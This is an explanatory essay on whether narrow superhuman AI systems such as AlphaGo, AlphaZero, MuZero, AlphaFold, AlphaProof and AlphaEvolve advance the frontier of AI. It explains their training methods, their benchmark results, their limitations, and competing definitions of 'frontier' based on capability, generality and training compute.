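# Do narrow superhuman AI systems such as AlphaFold and AlphaProof advance the AI frontier?

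## What do "narrow", "superhuman" and "frontier" mean here?

A narrow AI system is good at only one kind of task, no matter how good. The best-known examples come from Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind (now Google DeepMind). AlphaGo (2016) plays the board game Go. AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. AlphaProof (2024) proves mathematical statements, and AlphaEvolve (2025) improves computer programs. Each took a clear lead over other AI systems in its own domain, which we call a "narrow lead". A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do a wide range of tasks without being retrained for each one.

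AlphaFold predicts protein structures better than any scientist but cannot write a sentence, so whether it belongs at the frontier of AI depends on what "frontier" means. The definition matters in practice because laws, treaty proposals and developers' own promises put conditions on "frontier" development, and a laboratory that builds scientific tools needs to know whether those conditions cover those tools.

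### How such systems learn

A neural network uses a large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an input into an output. Training means adjusting them. In the simplest case, the developer provides examples with known answers, and a program repeatedly measures how far off the network's outputs are and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error.

*Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, describes how language models are trained in two stages. A model first learns to predict the next word across millions or billions of documents (pre-training), then trains further on smaller, curated datasets that steer its behaviour (fine-tuning). Most of its breadth comes from pre-training. People write about nearly everything, so a network that predicts their text well picks up some translation, programming and chemistry. AlphaFold trained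 on protein data, which has no comparable breadth.

Reinforcement learning trains a system through trial and reward instead of example answers. The system tries something, receives a score, and shifts its parameters towards whatever scored well. The easiest scorer to use is an automatic verifier, a program that checks an answer without human judgement. The rules of Go determine who won. Lean, a formal language with its own proof checker, accepts or rejects every step of a mathematical proof, and a test suite checks whether software does what it should. With a verifier, a system can practise millions of times without human supervision, and in a game it can practise against versions of itself (self-play). Nobody has an equally easy and reliable way to check whether an essay is good or diplomatic advice is sound.

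Test-time compute is the computation that a system uses on one problem after training. A Go program can look further ahead before it moves, and a language model can write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. The same trained network may therefore perform quite differently depending on how much computation its operator allows.

### Performance and generality

The usual vocabulary for comparing AlphaFold with a chatbot comes from Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who proposed it in *Levels of AGI* (2023). AGI, artificial general intelligence, loosely means a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Their scheme has two axes. Performance runs from Level 0 (no AI) to Level 5 and takes human beings as the measuring stick: Level 1 is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person, Level 2 ("Competent") reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, Level 3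 ("Expert") the 90th, Level 4 ("Virtuoso") the 99th, and Level 5 ("Superhuman") beats everyone. Generality has only two values, narrow and general. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the resulting grid, and these are the rows that matter most here:

| Level | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Simple rule-based programs such as SHRDLU (1971) | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
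| 4, Virtuoso | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
| 5, Superhuman | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | Not yet achieved |

Stockfish is a chess program, and AlphaZero is AlphaGo's successor for chess, shogi and Go. The right-hand column describes the chatbots of 2023, not the models of 2026. The layout has dated less than the entries because it separates how good a system is from how broad it is. A narrow system can be in the bottom row on the left while every general system is still at the top on the right.

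AlphaGo's place one level below AlphaZero is a little odd, given that it beat one of the world's strongest players. Its next major versions were clearly superhuman, in the sense of better than the best human experts at the task. Go players, like chess players, have Elo ratings based on their results, and the gap between two ratings predicts how often the weaker player will win. The best human player, Ke Jie, had a rating of about 3,700, according to a World Economic Forum (2017) article. AlphaGo Zero, a version that learned from self-play alone, passed 4,000 after three days of training, and an expanded version reached almost 5,200 after forty. On the standard formula, a player 1,500 points behind can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(1500/400)), or roughly one win in 5,600 games, though the formula isn't reliable for a gap that large.

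AlphaZero also shows that "general" is ambiguous. Its algorithm learned three games, so the method has some generality, but each trained network plays only the game it trained on. Morris and colleagues classify systems by what they can do, not the process behind it, which puts AlphaZero on the narrow side. Its algorithm might still be useful to people building something broader.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, criticize the two-valued axis, narrow or general, and replace it with five degrees of generality, the highest of which covers all human cognitive tasks. Their criticism seems fair. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such criteria, gives image generation and protein-structure prediction as examples of narrow capability under the scheme of Morris and colleagues, although an image generator can draw almost anything one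 describes. AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve are even harder to place because both contain language models. The two-valued axis is good enough for AlphaGo and AlphaFold.

Google DeepMind researchers have kept the distinction between narrow and general systems in later work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) covers general systems at Level 4, or "Exceptional AGI", which match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. AlphaFold falls outside that scope, but the researchers use it to support their assumption that human ability is not a ceiling for AI. They cite its understanding of proteins, which far exceeds any person's, as an example of AI working natively in a domain that people do not understand natively. A narrow system can therefore be evidence of how capable general systems might become, even if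 it is not a step toward building them.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) draws the line more explicitly. It defines AGI as the "Competent" level, roughly the median human on most cognitive tasks, and ASI, artificial superintelligence, as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. It excludes AlphaFold and AlphaGo from ASI by name because each is superhuman in a single domain. The theoretical measure behind these informal terms is the Legg-Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. Perfect play at Go would add very little to that average. The score also makes breadth a matter of degree, which avoids the problem with the two-valued axis, though nobody can compute it for a real system. The paper adds that current general models are already superhuman in many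 respects but still not general enough to count as AGI, so superhuman skill in some areas doesn't show that a system is narrow.

### Three things people call the frontier

In everyday use, "the frontier of AI" can mean the best result in a particular domain, so each task has its own frontier. AlphaFold was at the frontier of structure prediction in this sense. The phrase can also mean the level that the most capable general-purpose models have reached at a given time, which is the general frontier. Finally, it can mean the largest training runs, which analysts measure in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of several thousand models, follows this last sense and defines frontier models as those in the top five by training compute at their release.

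Size is an attractive yardstick because we can estimate it without deciding what intelligence is. It also tracks capability fairly well among language models. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) remark in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* that the most compute-intensive models are the most likely to advance the frontier, though their own data include a case that doesn't fit easily with this view.

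For more than two years, the largest known training runs were those of AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, programs that could only play Go. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) described a 300,000-fold rise in training compute from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) identifies the two Go programs, both published in 2017, as the first models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, over ten times the compute of any earlier model. Language models did not reach that scale until 2020, the year of OpenAI's GPT-3. Sevilla and colleagues cite an estimate by Lyzhov that GPT-3 needed only 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero.

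The comparison depends on what counts as training. A table from Epoch AI lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the threshold that Rahman and colleagues say it passed. The smaller figure probably leaves out self-play, and a rough reconstruction supports this. The method in Epoch AI's *Estimation* guide is to multiply the number of operations in one pass through the network by three for training, then by the number of examples. One pass through AlphaGo Zero's larger network takes about 3.4 × 10^10 operations, and the network trained on 3.1 million batches of 2,048 board positions. The product is 6.5 × 10^20, which matches the table. The system generated those positions by playing 29 million games against itself, with 1,600 simulations behind each move. At about 200 moves a game, this adds around 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

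For GPT-3, the same guide's shortcut is six operations per parameter per token, where a token is a word or part of one. With 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, that gives 3.15 × 10^23 operations. The two systems therefore used about the same training compute if self-play counts as training, and GPT-3 used nearly 500 times as much if it doesn't. Counting self-play seems more sensible, since AlphaGo Zero got its data that way. The exact ratio deserves little weight either way, because Epoch AI treats even its "confident" estimates as accurate only to within a factor of three.

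Epoch AI excluded both AlphaGo models as outliers from a study of how fast frontier training runs grow, reasoning that game-playing systems are not typical of modern machine learning and that most of their compute went into simulating games. With them included, the best fit shows a slowdown in 2018 and growth of 3.3 times a year since. Excluding them is reasonable for forecasting language models, but it also implies that a list of the largest training runs identifies the general frontier only after someone removes the narrow systems by hand.

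Since then the two have mostly moved together. Of the 81 models above 10^23 FLOP that Rahman and colleagues had found by spring 2024, 69 were language models, and the only game-playing systems were the two from 2017. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run as of July 2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than a thousand times as much as GPT-3. Larger runs may exist, because many developers no longer publish the information needed to estimate their training compute.

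For its 2023 summit, the UK government defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and "match or exceed the capabilities ...". The definition doesn't mention compute or require a particular design, and the paper says that future frontier systems may not be language models at all. The paper sets aside "powerful narrow AI", giving AlphaGo, AlphaFold and the image generator DALL·E 3 as examples, because these systems cannot perform as wide a variety of tasks.

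That exclusion carries only modest authority. The UK government made it because the paper's focus was limited, did not claim that narrow systems are harmless, and stated that the document was not a policy position. Still, this use of "frontier" fits the grid of Morris and colleagues, and it clearly places AlphaFold outside the general frontier, even though AlphaFold holds a record in its domain.

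A system can advance the general frontier without being part of it. Most directly, developers of general-purpose models may adopt a training or search technique first developed on a game or a proof checker. A general model that trains hard on mathematics, for example, might also improve at other tasks. A narrow tool could speed up AI development by producing better chips or faster code. A famous success can also attract money and spur rivals, who may then spend what they raise on general models.

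## How did AlphaGo and AlphaFold become superhuman at one task?

AlphaGo combined playing against itself with a search through possible moves, whereas AlphaFold learned from a public archive of laboratory results. Most kinds of work don't offer this kind of practice or data.

### A search guided by two networks

In principle, a computer could play Go perfectly by following every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game. A position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so there are roughly 250^150, or 10^360, sequences, compared with around 10^124 in chess. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes two ways to shrink the problem, and AlphaGo used a neural network for each. One network picked out plausible moves, so the program could consider only those. The other estimated who was winning, so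 the program could stop before the end of the game.

The policy network takes a board position and assigns a probability to every legal move. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves of strong human players, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. It predicted the human move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier program. A copy of the network then improved by playing against older versions of itself, and went on to win more than 80% of its games against the original.

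AlphaGo's value network takes a position and estimates the game's final result as a single number. DeepMind first trained it on complete human games, but successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the network memorized the games instead of learning to evaluate positions. Its error was 0.19 on positions from its training data and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then generated 30 million self-play games and trained the network on one position from each. This made the error nearly equal on training positions (0.226) and new ones (0.234).

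Tree search joins the networks. The program runs thousands of simulations from the current position, and each one goes through the same steps:

1. Starting at the current position, the simulation follows one move after another through the tree of continuations explored so far, until it reaches a position at the tree's edge.
2. The policy network assigns probabilities to the moves available there.
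3. The value network estimates the result. AlphaGo averaged this estimate with the outcome of a quick game played to the end by a much faster and weaker policy.
4. The program passes the result back up the path and updates the average value and visit count of every move along it.

When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits. The important detail is how a simulation chooses among moves in the first step. It takes the move *a* with the highest value of

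Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average result of earlier simulations through move a, from −1 (loss) to +1 (win). P(a) is the policy network's probability for the move, also called its prior. N(a) is the number of visits to the move, N is the total for all moves in that position, and c is a constant that controls how much the program explores. The second term is a bonus for moves with a high prior but few visits.

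Suppose that c is 1 and that 100 simulations have passed through a position with three candidate moves:

| Move | Prior P | Visits | Average value Q | Bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 80 | 0.20 | 0.6 × 10 / 81 = 0.07 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.3 | 15 | 0.10 | 0.3 × 10 / 16 = 0.19 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.1 | 5 | 0.00 | 0.1 × 10 / 6 = 0.17 | 0.17 |

The next simulation goes to B, even though A has the better average. If it returns a poor result of −0.22, B's average drops to 0.08 and its sum to about 0.26, so the following simulation returns to A. A result of +0.90 would raise B's average to 0.15 and keep the search on B. Move C can still be chosen later, because its bonus grows with √N as long as it isn't visited. If none of the averages changed, the search would return to C after about 220 total visits. A low initial probability from the policy network therefore delays the discovery of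 a good move but doesn't prevent it.

Somewhat surprisingly, the search worked better with the original policy network, trained on human moves, than with the self-play copy that had beaten it. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while the copy concentrates on a single best one.

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. No program had previously beaten a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, 4–1.

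### From human games to unknown rules

DeepMind's next three systems each did without something AlphaGo had needed. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes a version that used no human games. It started from random play, took only the positions of the stones as input, and merged the policy and value networks into one. It also evaluated positions using the network's estimates instead of playing quick games to the end.

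A program can teach itself in this way because search makes any network play better. The network proposes move probabilities p, and the search turns them into improved probabilities π, based on how often it visited each move. After each game, training shifts p towards π and the network's value estimate v towards the actual result z by minimizing (z − v)² − π · log p, plus a term that keeps the parameters small. The next search then starts from a better network and produces better probabilities for it to learn from. After three days, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. It ran on four of Google's specialized TPU chips, whereas the earlier version had needed 48, according to Scientific American.

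*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which dropped the features of AlphaGo Zero that were specific to Go. A Go position keeps its meaning when rotated or mirrored, so AlphaGo Zero could get eight training positions from one. AlphaZero left this out because it doesn't work in chess, where pawns only move forward. It also allowed for draws, and used almost identical settings for chess, shogi and Go. AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the shogi program Elmo after less than two, though with 5,000 TPUs generating the games. In 100-game matches, it beat Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, and Elmo with 90 wins and 8 losses. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, which suggests that its network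 was much better at picking out the positions worth examining.

AlphaZero used the same algorithm for every game but trained a separate network for each one from random parameters, so the chess network gained nothing from the Go network's training. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, calls AlphaZero the first demonstration that a program can be both general and strong, which is true of the algorithm but not of the individual networks.

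AlphaZero still needed the rules, because its search had to know which position follows from each move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) describes MuZero, which learns a substitute for the rules. One part of the system converts the board or screen into a list of numbers called the hidden state. A second part predicts how an action will change the hidden state and what reward will follow. A third predicts good moves and the likely outcome. The hidden state need not resemble a board, because training only requires that the predicted rewards, moves and outcomes match what happens in play and what the search recommends.

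MuZero matched AlphaZero at all three board games and set new records on a collection of 57 Atari video games, beating the previous best system in 42 of them. Its main Atari runs still used 20 billion frames of practice per game, or more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. Planning helped less on Atari than in Go, and the benefit levelled off at about 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the learned model was less accurate on Atari. The algorithm became much more general between 2016 and 2019, but each trained network still played only one game.

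### How AlphaFold predicts a structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids, also called residues. The chain's folded shape helps to explain what the protein does and which drugs might bind to it, but finding that shape in a laboratory takes months or years. By 2021 experimenters had determined the structures of around 100,000 unique proteins, while databases held billions of protein sequences, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021). Even for human proteins, experimental structures covered only 17% of the residues, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021).

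AlphaFold 2, the version that made the breakthrough, starts with the protein's sequence and looks up related sequences from other organisms. These contain indirect evidence about the protein's shape. If two residues touch in the folded protein and a mutation makes one larger, the protein may stop working unless the other becomes smaller. Across many related proteins, residues that touch therefore tend to change together, even when they are far apart along the chain. AlphaFold 2 also receives a few known structures of similar proteins, where any exist.

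The main network, called the Evoformer, works on two tables. One contains the related sequences, and the other has an entry for every pair of residues that represents how the two relate in space. Over 48 successive blocks, the Evoformer passes information back and forth between the tables. It uses attention, a mechanism also central to language models, to compute how much each part of the input should influence every other part. If residue 1 is close to residue 2, and residue 2 is close to residue 3, then residues 1 and 3 can't be very far apart. The network is therefore built to update the entry for each pair using the entries that connect both residues to a third.

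A second network, the structure module, turns the result into coordinates. It treats each residue as a separate rigid piece, starts every piece at the same point, and then moves and rotates them into position. It can temporarily break the chain, which lets it adjust one region without moving the rest of the protein. AlphaFold then feeds the output back through the whole network several times to refine it.

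AlphaFold also estimates its own accuracy for every residue, with a score from 0 to 100 called pLDDT. In a test on 10,795 protein chains released after its training data, the scores had a correlation of 0.76 with actual accuracy. Biologists can therefore rely on the high-scoring parts of a prediction and treat the rest with caution.

DeepMind trained the network on the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive of experimental structures. An early version predicted structures for about 350,000 protein sequences whose structures were unknown, and the team added its most confident predictions to the final version's training data. The main training took about eleven days on 128 TPU cores, much less hardware than the 5,000 chips AlphaZero used for self-play.

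The decisive test was CASP14, the 2020 round of a competition held every two years. The organizers collect protein structures that laboratories have recently solved but not yet released, and teams submit predictions without seeing them. AlphaFold's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. The measure excludes the worst-fitting 5% of residues, which lowers the reported error for every method. *AlphaFold two years on* (2024) reports that predictions had rarely reached near-experimental quality before (a score above 90 out of 100 on CASP's usual scale), and that AlphaFold reached it on most of the targets.

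"Superhuman" means something different for AlphaFold than it does in Go. No person could work out the position of every atom in a protein from its sequence, so there was no human champion to beat. AlphaFold competed with other programs and, in a sense, with laboratory experiments.

### AlphaFold 3 and the specialists of 2026

AlphaFold 2 predicted only protein structures, but proteins in a cell work together with other molecules. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes a successor that predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs. To handle this variety of chemistry, the developers replaced the structure module with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. In training, the model learns to recover true atomic coordinates from ones with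 random noise added. To make a prediction, it starts from pure noise and removes it step by step.

The new design also relies less on related sequences and drops the rigid residue pieces. *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2*, a review of AI in structural biology, notes that the new structure module discards nearly everything credited for AlphaFold 2's success. As with AlphaZero, the developers removed parts specific to one problem and ended up with a system that covered more cases. Its range is still narrow compared with a chatbot's, since every output is an arrangement of atoms.

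AlphaFold can fairly be called superhuman on proteins, but not on everything it can predict. AlphaFold 3 beat traditional docking programs, which predict how a small molecule sits in a protein, on a set of 428 cases, even though only those programs received information from the solved structure. On ten public RNA targets from the next round of CASP, it outperformed the best purely automatic entry but fell short of a team that combined software with human expertise.

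By 2026, several specialist systems had overtaken AlphaFold 3, according to their developers. In February, Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company spun out of Google DeepMind, announced that its IsoDDE system had more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult test involving small molecules bound to proteins unlike those in the training data. In May, Biohub (2026), a research organization, released ESMFold2, which builds on a language model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences instead of human text. Biohub claims that ESMFold2 has the best results on standard tests of predicting how proteins bind to one another and to antibodies.

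Both claims come from the developers, but Biohub also has some evidence beyond benchmarks. Its researchers used ESMFold2 to design proteins that bind to five targets in cancer and immunology, and the designs worked in the laboratory. That is a harder test than predicting a structure that someone has already measured. AlphaFold is still widely used. The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* describes the addition of almost two million predicted complexes to AlphaFold's public database.

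### What AlphaFold gets wrong

Many of AlphaFold's weaknesses reflect gaps in its data. AlphaFold 2's accuracy drops sharply when it finds fewer than about 30 related sequences, but having more than about 100 adds little. When Jumper and colleagues removed two of its sequence databases, accuracy barely changed for most CASP14 predictions but fell by more than 20 points out of 100 for a few. AlphaFold 2 is also weak on proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with different proteins. AlphaFold 3 predicts complexes of different proteins much better, but it depends on related sequences about as much.

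A more basic problem is that proteins bend, open and close as they work, but the archive mostly shows them in one position, and AlphaFold learned to reproduce what the archive contains. Abramson and colleagues give the example of cereblon, which is open on its own and closes when certain molecules bind to it. AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed form in both cases. Running it repeatedly with different random starting points doesn't produce a realistic range of shapes either.

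The switch to diffusion also introduced problems. AlphaFold 3 sometimes predicts a plausible structure for protein regions that have no fixed structure, though usually with a low confidence score. In 4.4% of cases in the small-molecule test, it produced the mirror image of part of a molecule, which can matter a great deal in a drug. It also sometimes places atoms on top of one another. For antibodies, the best results require running the system as many as 1,000 times from different starting points and keeping the prediction with the highest confidence.

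### The effect on structural biology

AlphaFold does not seem to have replaced laboratory work. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, finds that the rate of experimental structure determination has hardly changed since 2021. Researchers seem to use the predictions to help with experiments, for instance as a starting point for interpreting X-ray data.

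The predictions do appear to have changed what biologists study. Hill and Stein estimate that basic research on proteins with no previous structure rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. This points to a shift in attention, but not necessarily to more research overall. They find no sign so far that early drug development has moved towards these proteins. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, analyse 245,396 experimental structures and find that the share of work on novel proteins had been declining for years but stopped declining after AlphaFold 2 came out. Their paper is a preprint, and other things in biology also changed after 2021, but the two teams reached similar conclusions using different methods.

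AlphaFold does not seem to have drawn biologists permanently closer to AI research. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) estimates that AlphaFold's effect on how often structural biologists work with computer scientists shrank between 2022 and 2024. The researchers attribute this to easier tools, which made computer scientists less necessary. This seems plausible, though the trend alone can't confirm it.

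### Conditions that most work lacks

DeepMind could simulate Go perfectly. The rules determine exactly what follows from each move, applying them takes very little computation, and every game ends with a clear winner. Both players also see the full state of the game, unlike in poker, which MuZero's developers say their method does not directly address. They also say that earlier planning systems did not carry over to robotics, industrial control or digital assistants because they needed to know in advance how their environment would respond. MuZero relaxes that requirement, but it still needs an environment where it can fail millions of times with little harm or expense and receive a reliable score each time.

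AlphaFold could learn from protein structures that biologists had already measured. Structural biologists founded the PDB in the 1970s and have shared their results through it ever since, pairing each protein's sequence with its measured shape. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, a tribute written for a medical prize that the AlphaFold team won, stresses that the achievement rested on decades of this experimental work. The field also had a blind test, CASP, which has run since 1994. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* recounts how accuracy improved only slowly until 2016, with the hardest proteins out of reach. Because CASP tested programs on unpublished structures, nobody could tune a program to the answers, and the field could recognize a real advance when it came.

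No program can reliably simulate how a class of thirty pupils would respond to a different explanation, and a teacher can't give the same class the same lesson a million times. Some of a lesson's effects appear years later, and people disagree about which effects matter most. There is no archive of 100,000 lessons with the correct plan attached to each. Much of management, medicine, law and politics has similar difficulties, as does much scientific research, including choosing which question to study.

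The conditions can fail even in neighbouring parts of biology. The PDB contains relatively few examples of proteins bound to drug-like molecules, and models trained on it are less accurate on new ones. Pharmaceutical companies hold many more such structures privately. A consortium of them trained an open-source model, OpenFold3, on more than 20,000 private structures, and it did considerably better than models trained on public data, according to IRIB News' *هوش مصنوعی با دادههای محرمانه، سرعت کشف دارو را افزایش میدهد*, a Persian summary of a report in *Nature*. OpenBind, a project with UK government funding, is trying to fill the same gap by publishing thousands of new structures. Formal mathematics and programming are in a better position because they have automatic verifiers.

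## How narrow are AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve, which contain language models?

AlphaProof proves mathematical statements and AlphaEvolve searches for programs that score well on a test, so both do narrow work. Both rely on Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose models, but to very different degrees. In the 2024 version of AlphaProof, Gemini mainly prepared problems for a specialised prover. In AlphaEvolve, and in a 2026 successor to AlphaProof called AlphaProof Nexus, Gemini generates the ideas.

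### Proving theorems as a game

Mathematicians usually write proofs in a mixture of ordinary language and symbols, and other mathematicians check them. In Lean, a proof is a computer program. It begins with a goal, the statement to prove, and each line applies a tactic, an elementary step such as splitting a claim into cases. Lean keeps a list of the remaining goals and accepts the proof when the list is empty. For example, to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n, one tactic could split the goal into a case for even n and a case for odd n, and further tactics would have to prove both.

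*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which is modelled on AlphaZero because proving a theorem in Lean is like playing Go. The remaining goals are the position, tactics are the moves, and a complete proof is a win. A language model suggests tactics, and a tree search explores where they lead. When the search finds a proof that Lean accepts, training makes the model more likely to suggest similar tactics.

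In Go, a program that learns by self-play has an opponent that improves along with it, so its games are always of about the right difficulty. A theorem prover has no opponent, and people have written relatively few problems in Lean, so the developers fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate problems from English into Lean. Thomas Hubert, one of the developers, put the number at 1 million problem statements, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz* (2024). Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release about the paper, gives 80 million formal statements. Both figures could be right if the model wrote dozens of formal versions of each problem.

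AlphaProof can learn from a badly translated problem because it is usually still a definite mathematical statement, even if it isn't the one the original author meant. AlphaProof tries both to prove and to disprove each statement, and Lean checks the result either way, so false statements are useful for training too. Translation errors matter much more when someone wants the answer to a particular question.

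AlphaProof trained in this way on millions of problems in the weeks before its first major test. For the hardest problems, Hubert and colleagues added a further stage called test-time reinforcement learning. The system generates up to millions of variants of the problem and trains on those before it returns to the original. If the problem concerns all whole numbers, a variant might cover only even numbers, or assume an extra fact that makes the proof easier. The system will be able to prove some of the variants, and each verified proof shifts the network's parameters towards techniques that may help with the original problem.

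AlphaGo also used a lot of computation on each move, but its networks stayed the same during a match. AlphaProof's network changes while it works on a problem, because it trains on many variations of that problem and in effect becomes a specialist in it. This can take several days, and a student sitting an exam can't prepare this way after seeing the questions.

### The 2024 Mathematical Olympiad

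The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly competition for pre-university students, with six problems. In 2024 AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

All four solutions earned full marks, for a total of 28 points out of 42. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that this combined result was at the top of the silver range, one point below the gold medal threshold of 29. The systems solved one problem within minutes but needed up to three days for others, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours each.

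The systems also had help before they started. People translated the contest problems into formal language by hand, though the announcement doesn't say who they were. Four of the problems asked contestants to find an answer before proving it, such as all pairs of numbers with some property. Lean can check a proof that a given answer is right, but a person or another program has to propose the answer. According to a passage from the AlphaProof paper that a reader quotes in Wieser's *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025), an online forum thread, the developers asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, for hundreds of candidate answers, which included the correct answer to all four problems. AlphaProof proved only three problems in total, so having the right answer was not always enough.

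In AlphaGeometry 2, unlike in AlphaProof, a language model suggests additions to a diagram, and a separate program works out the logical consequences by fixed rules. For the 2024 Olympiad's geometry problem, the system added a point E that forms a right angle with two existing points. This produced several pairs of similar triangles, and the proof followed from those. AlphaGeometry 2 needed 19 seconds once it had the formal version of the problem. It could solve 83% of the Olympiad's geometry problems from the previous 25 years, compared with 53% for the first AlphaGeometry.

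AlphaProof clearly led other AI systems in a narrow area in 2024, since none had reached medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad before. But it was not superhuman, because 58 of the 609 contestants won gold medals, all with higher scores than AlphaProof and in much less time. Olympiad problems are also a limited kind of mathematics, because each has a known solution that a talented student can find in a few hours.

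### How AlphaEvolve improves a program

AlphaEvolve applies Gemini to a wider set of problems. The user supplies a starting program, which can be a bare skeleton, and an evaluator that runs any proposed program and gives it a score. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system then repeats the following loop:

1. A piece of software called the prompt sampler builds a request to the language models, using programs from earlier rounds.
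2. Gemini models propose changes to the code. The faster model, Gemini Flash, produces many suggestions, and the stronger one, Gemini Pro, produces fewer but better ones.
3. The evaluator runs each new program and scores it.
4. A database stores the programs with their scores. An evolutionary algorithm, which favours successful programs as parents of new ones, chooses which of them to use in the next request.

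The evaluator matters because language models often produce code that looks sensible but doesn't work. AlphaEvolve can tolerate many bad suggestions as long as an occasional one is better than what it already has. If only one suggestion in 500 improved the score, a person would soon give up reading them, but an evaluator that takes a second to run could test all 500 in under ten minutes.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, which are grids of numbers, using 48 multiplications of single numbers when the entries are complex numbers. The ordinary method uses 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method also works on 4×4 matrices if each is treated as a 2×2 grid of smaller matrices. Using it at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

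The saving of one multiplication in 49 compounds when one applies the method to blocks within blocks. A 1,024×1,024 matrix has five such levels, because 4⁵ = 1,024, so the number of multiplications falls from 49⁵ to 48⁵, or by about 10%. This count ignores additions and the time needed to move data, so a real computer might not run any faster.

AlphaEvolve found the method with 48 multiplications by rewriting a program that searches for such methods. The changes took 15 rounds of mutation and affected several parts of the search, including how it started and how it measured errors. AlphaEvolve, which contains a general-purpose language model, thus outperformed AlphaTensor on this task, although AlphaTensor was an earlier Google DeepMind system that specialised in matrix multiplication. For 4×4 matrices, AlphaTensor had found improvements only in binary arithmetic, where every number is 0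 or 1.

Google DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in several areas of mathematics. It reports that the system matched the best known solution in roughly 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. One improvement was on the kissing number problem, which asks how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. For circles on a flat surface, the answer is six. In eleven dimensions nobody knows the answer, but AlphaEvolve set a new record by finding an arrangement of 593 spheres.

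*The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes a later, more detailed study in which a group of mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It improved slightly on the best known result in 23, matched it in 36, and fell short in 8. Some of the same people contributed to both projects and the problems probably overlap, so these results don't independently confirm the first figures. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, thought an expert in the relevant area might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. If he is right, AlphaEvolve's advantage is mostly speed and range. Google DeepMind could set up most of its experiments within hours, and few mathematicians could work on 67 problems in so many areas.

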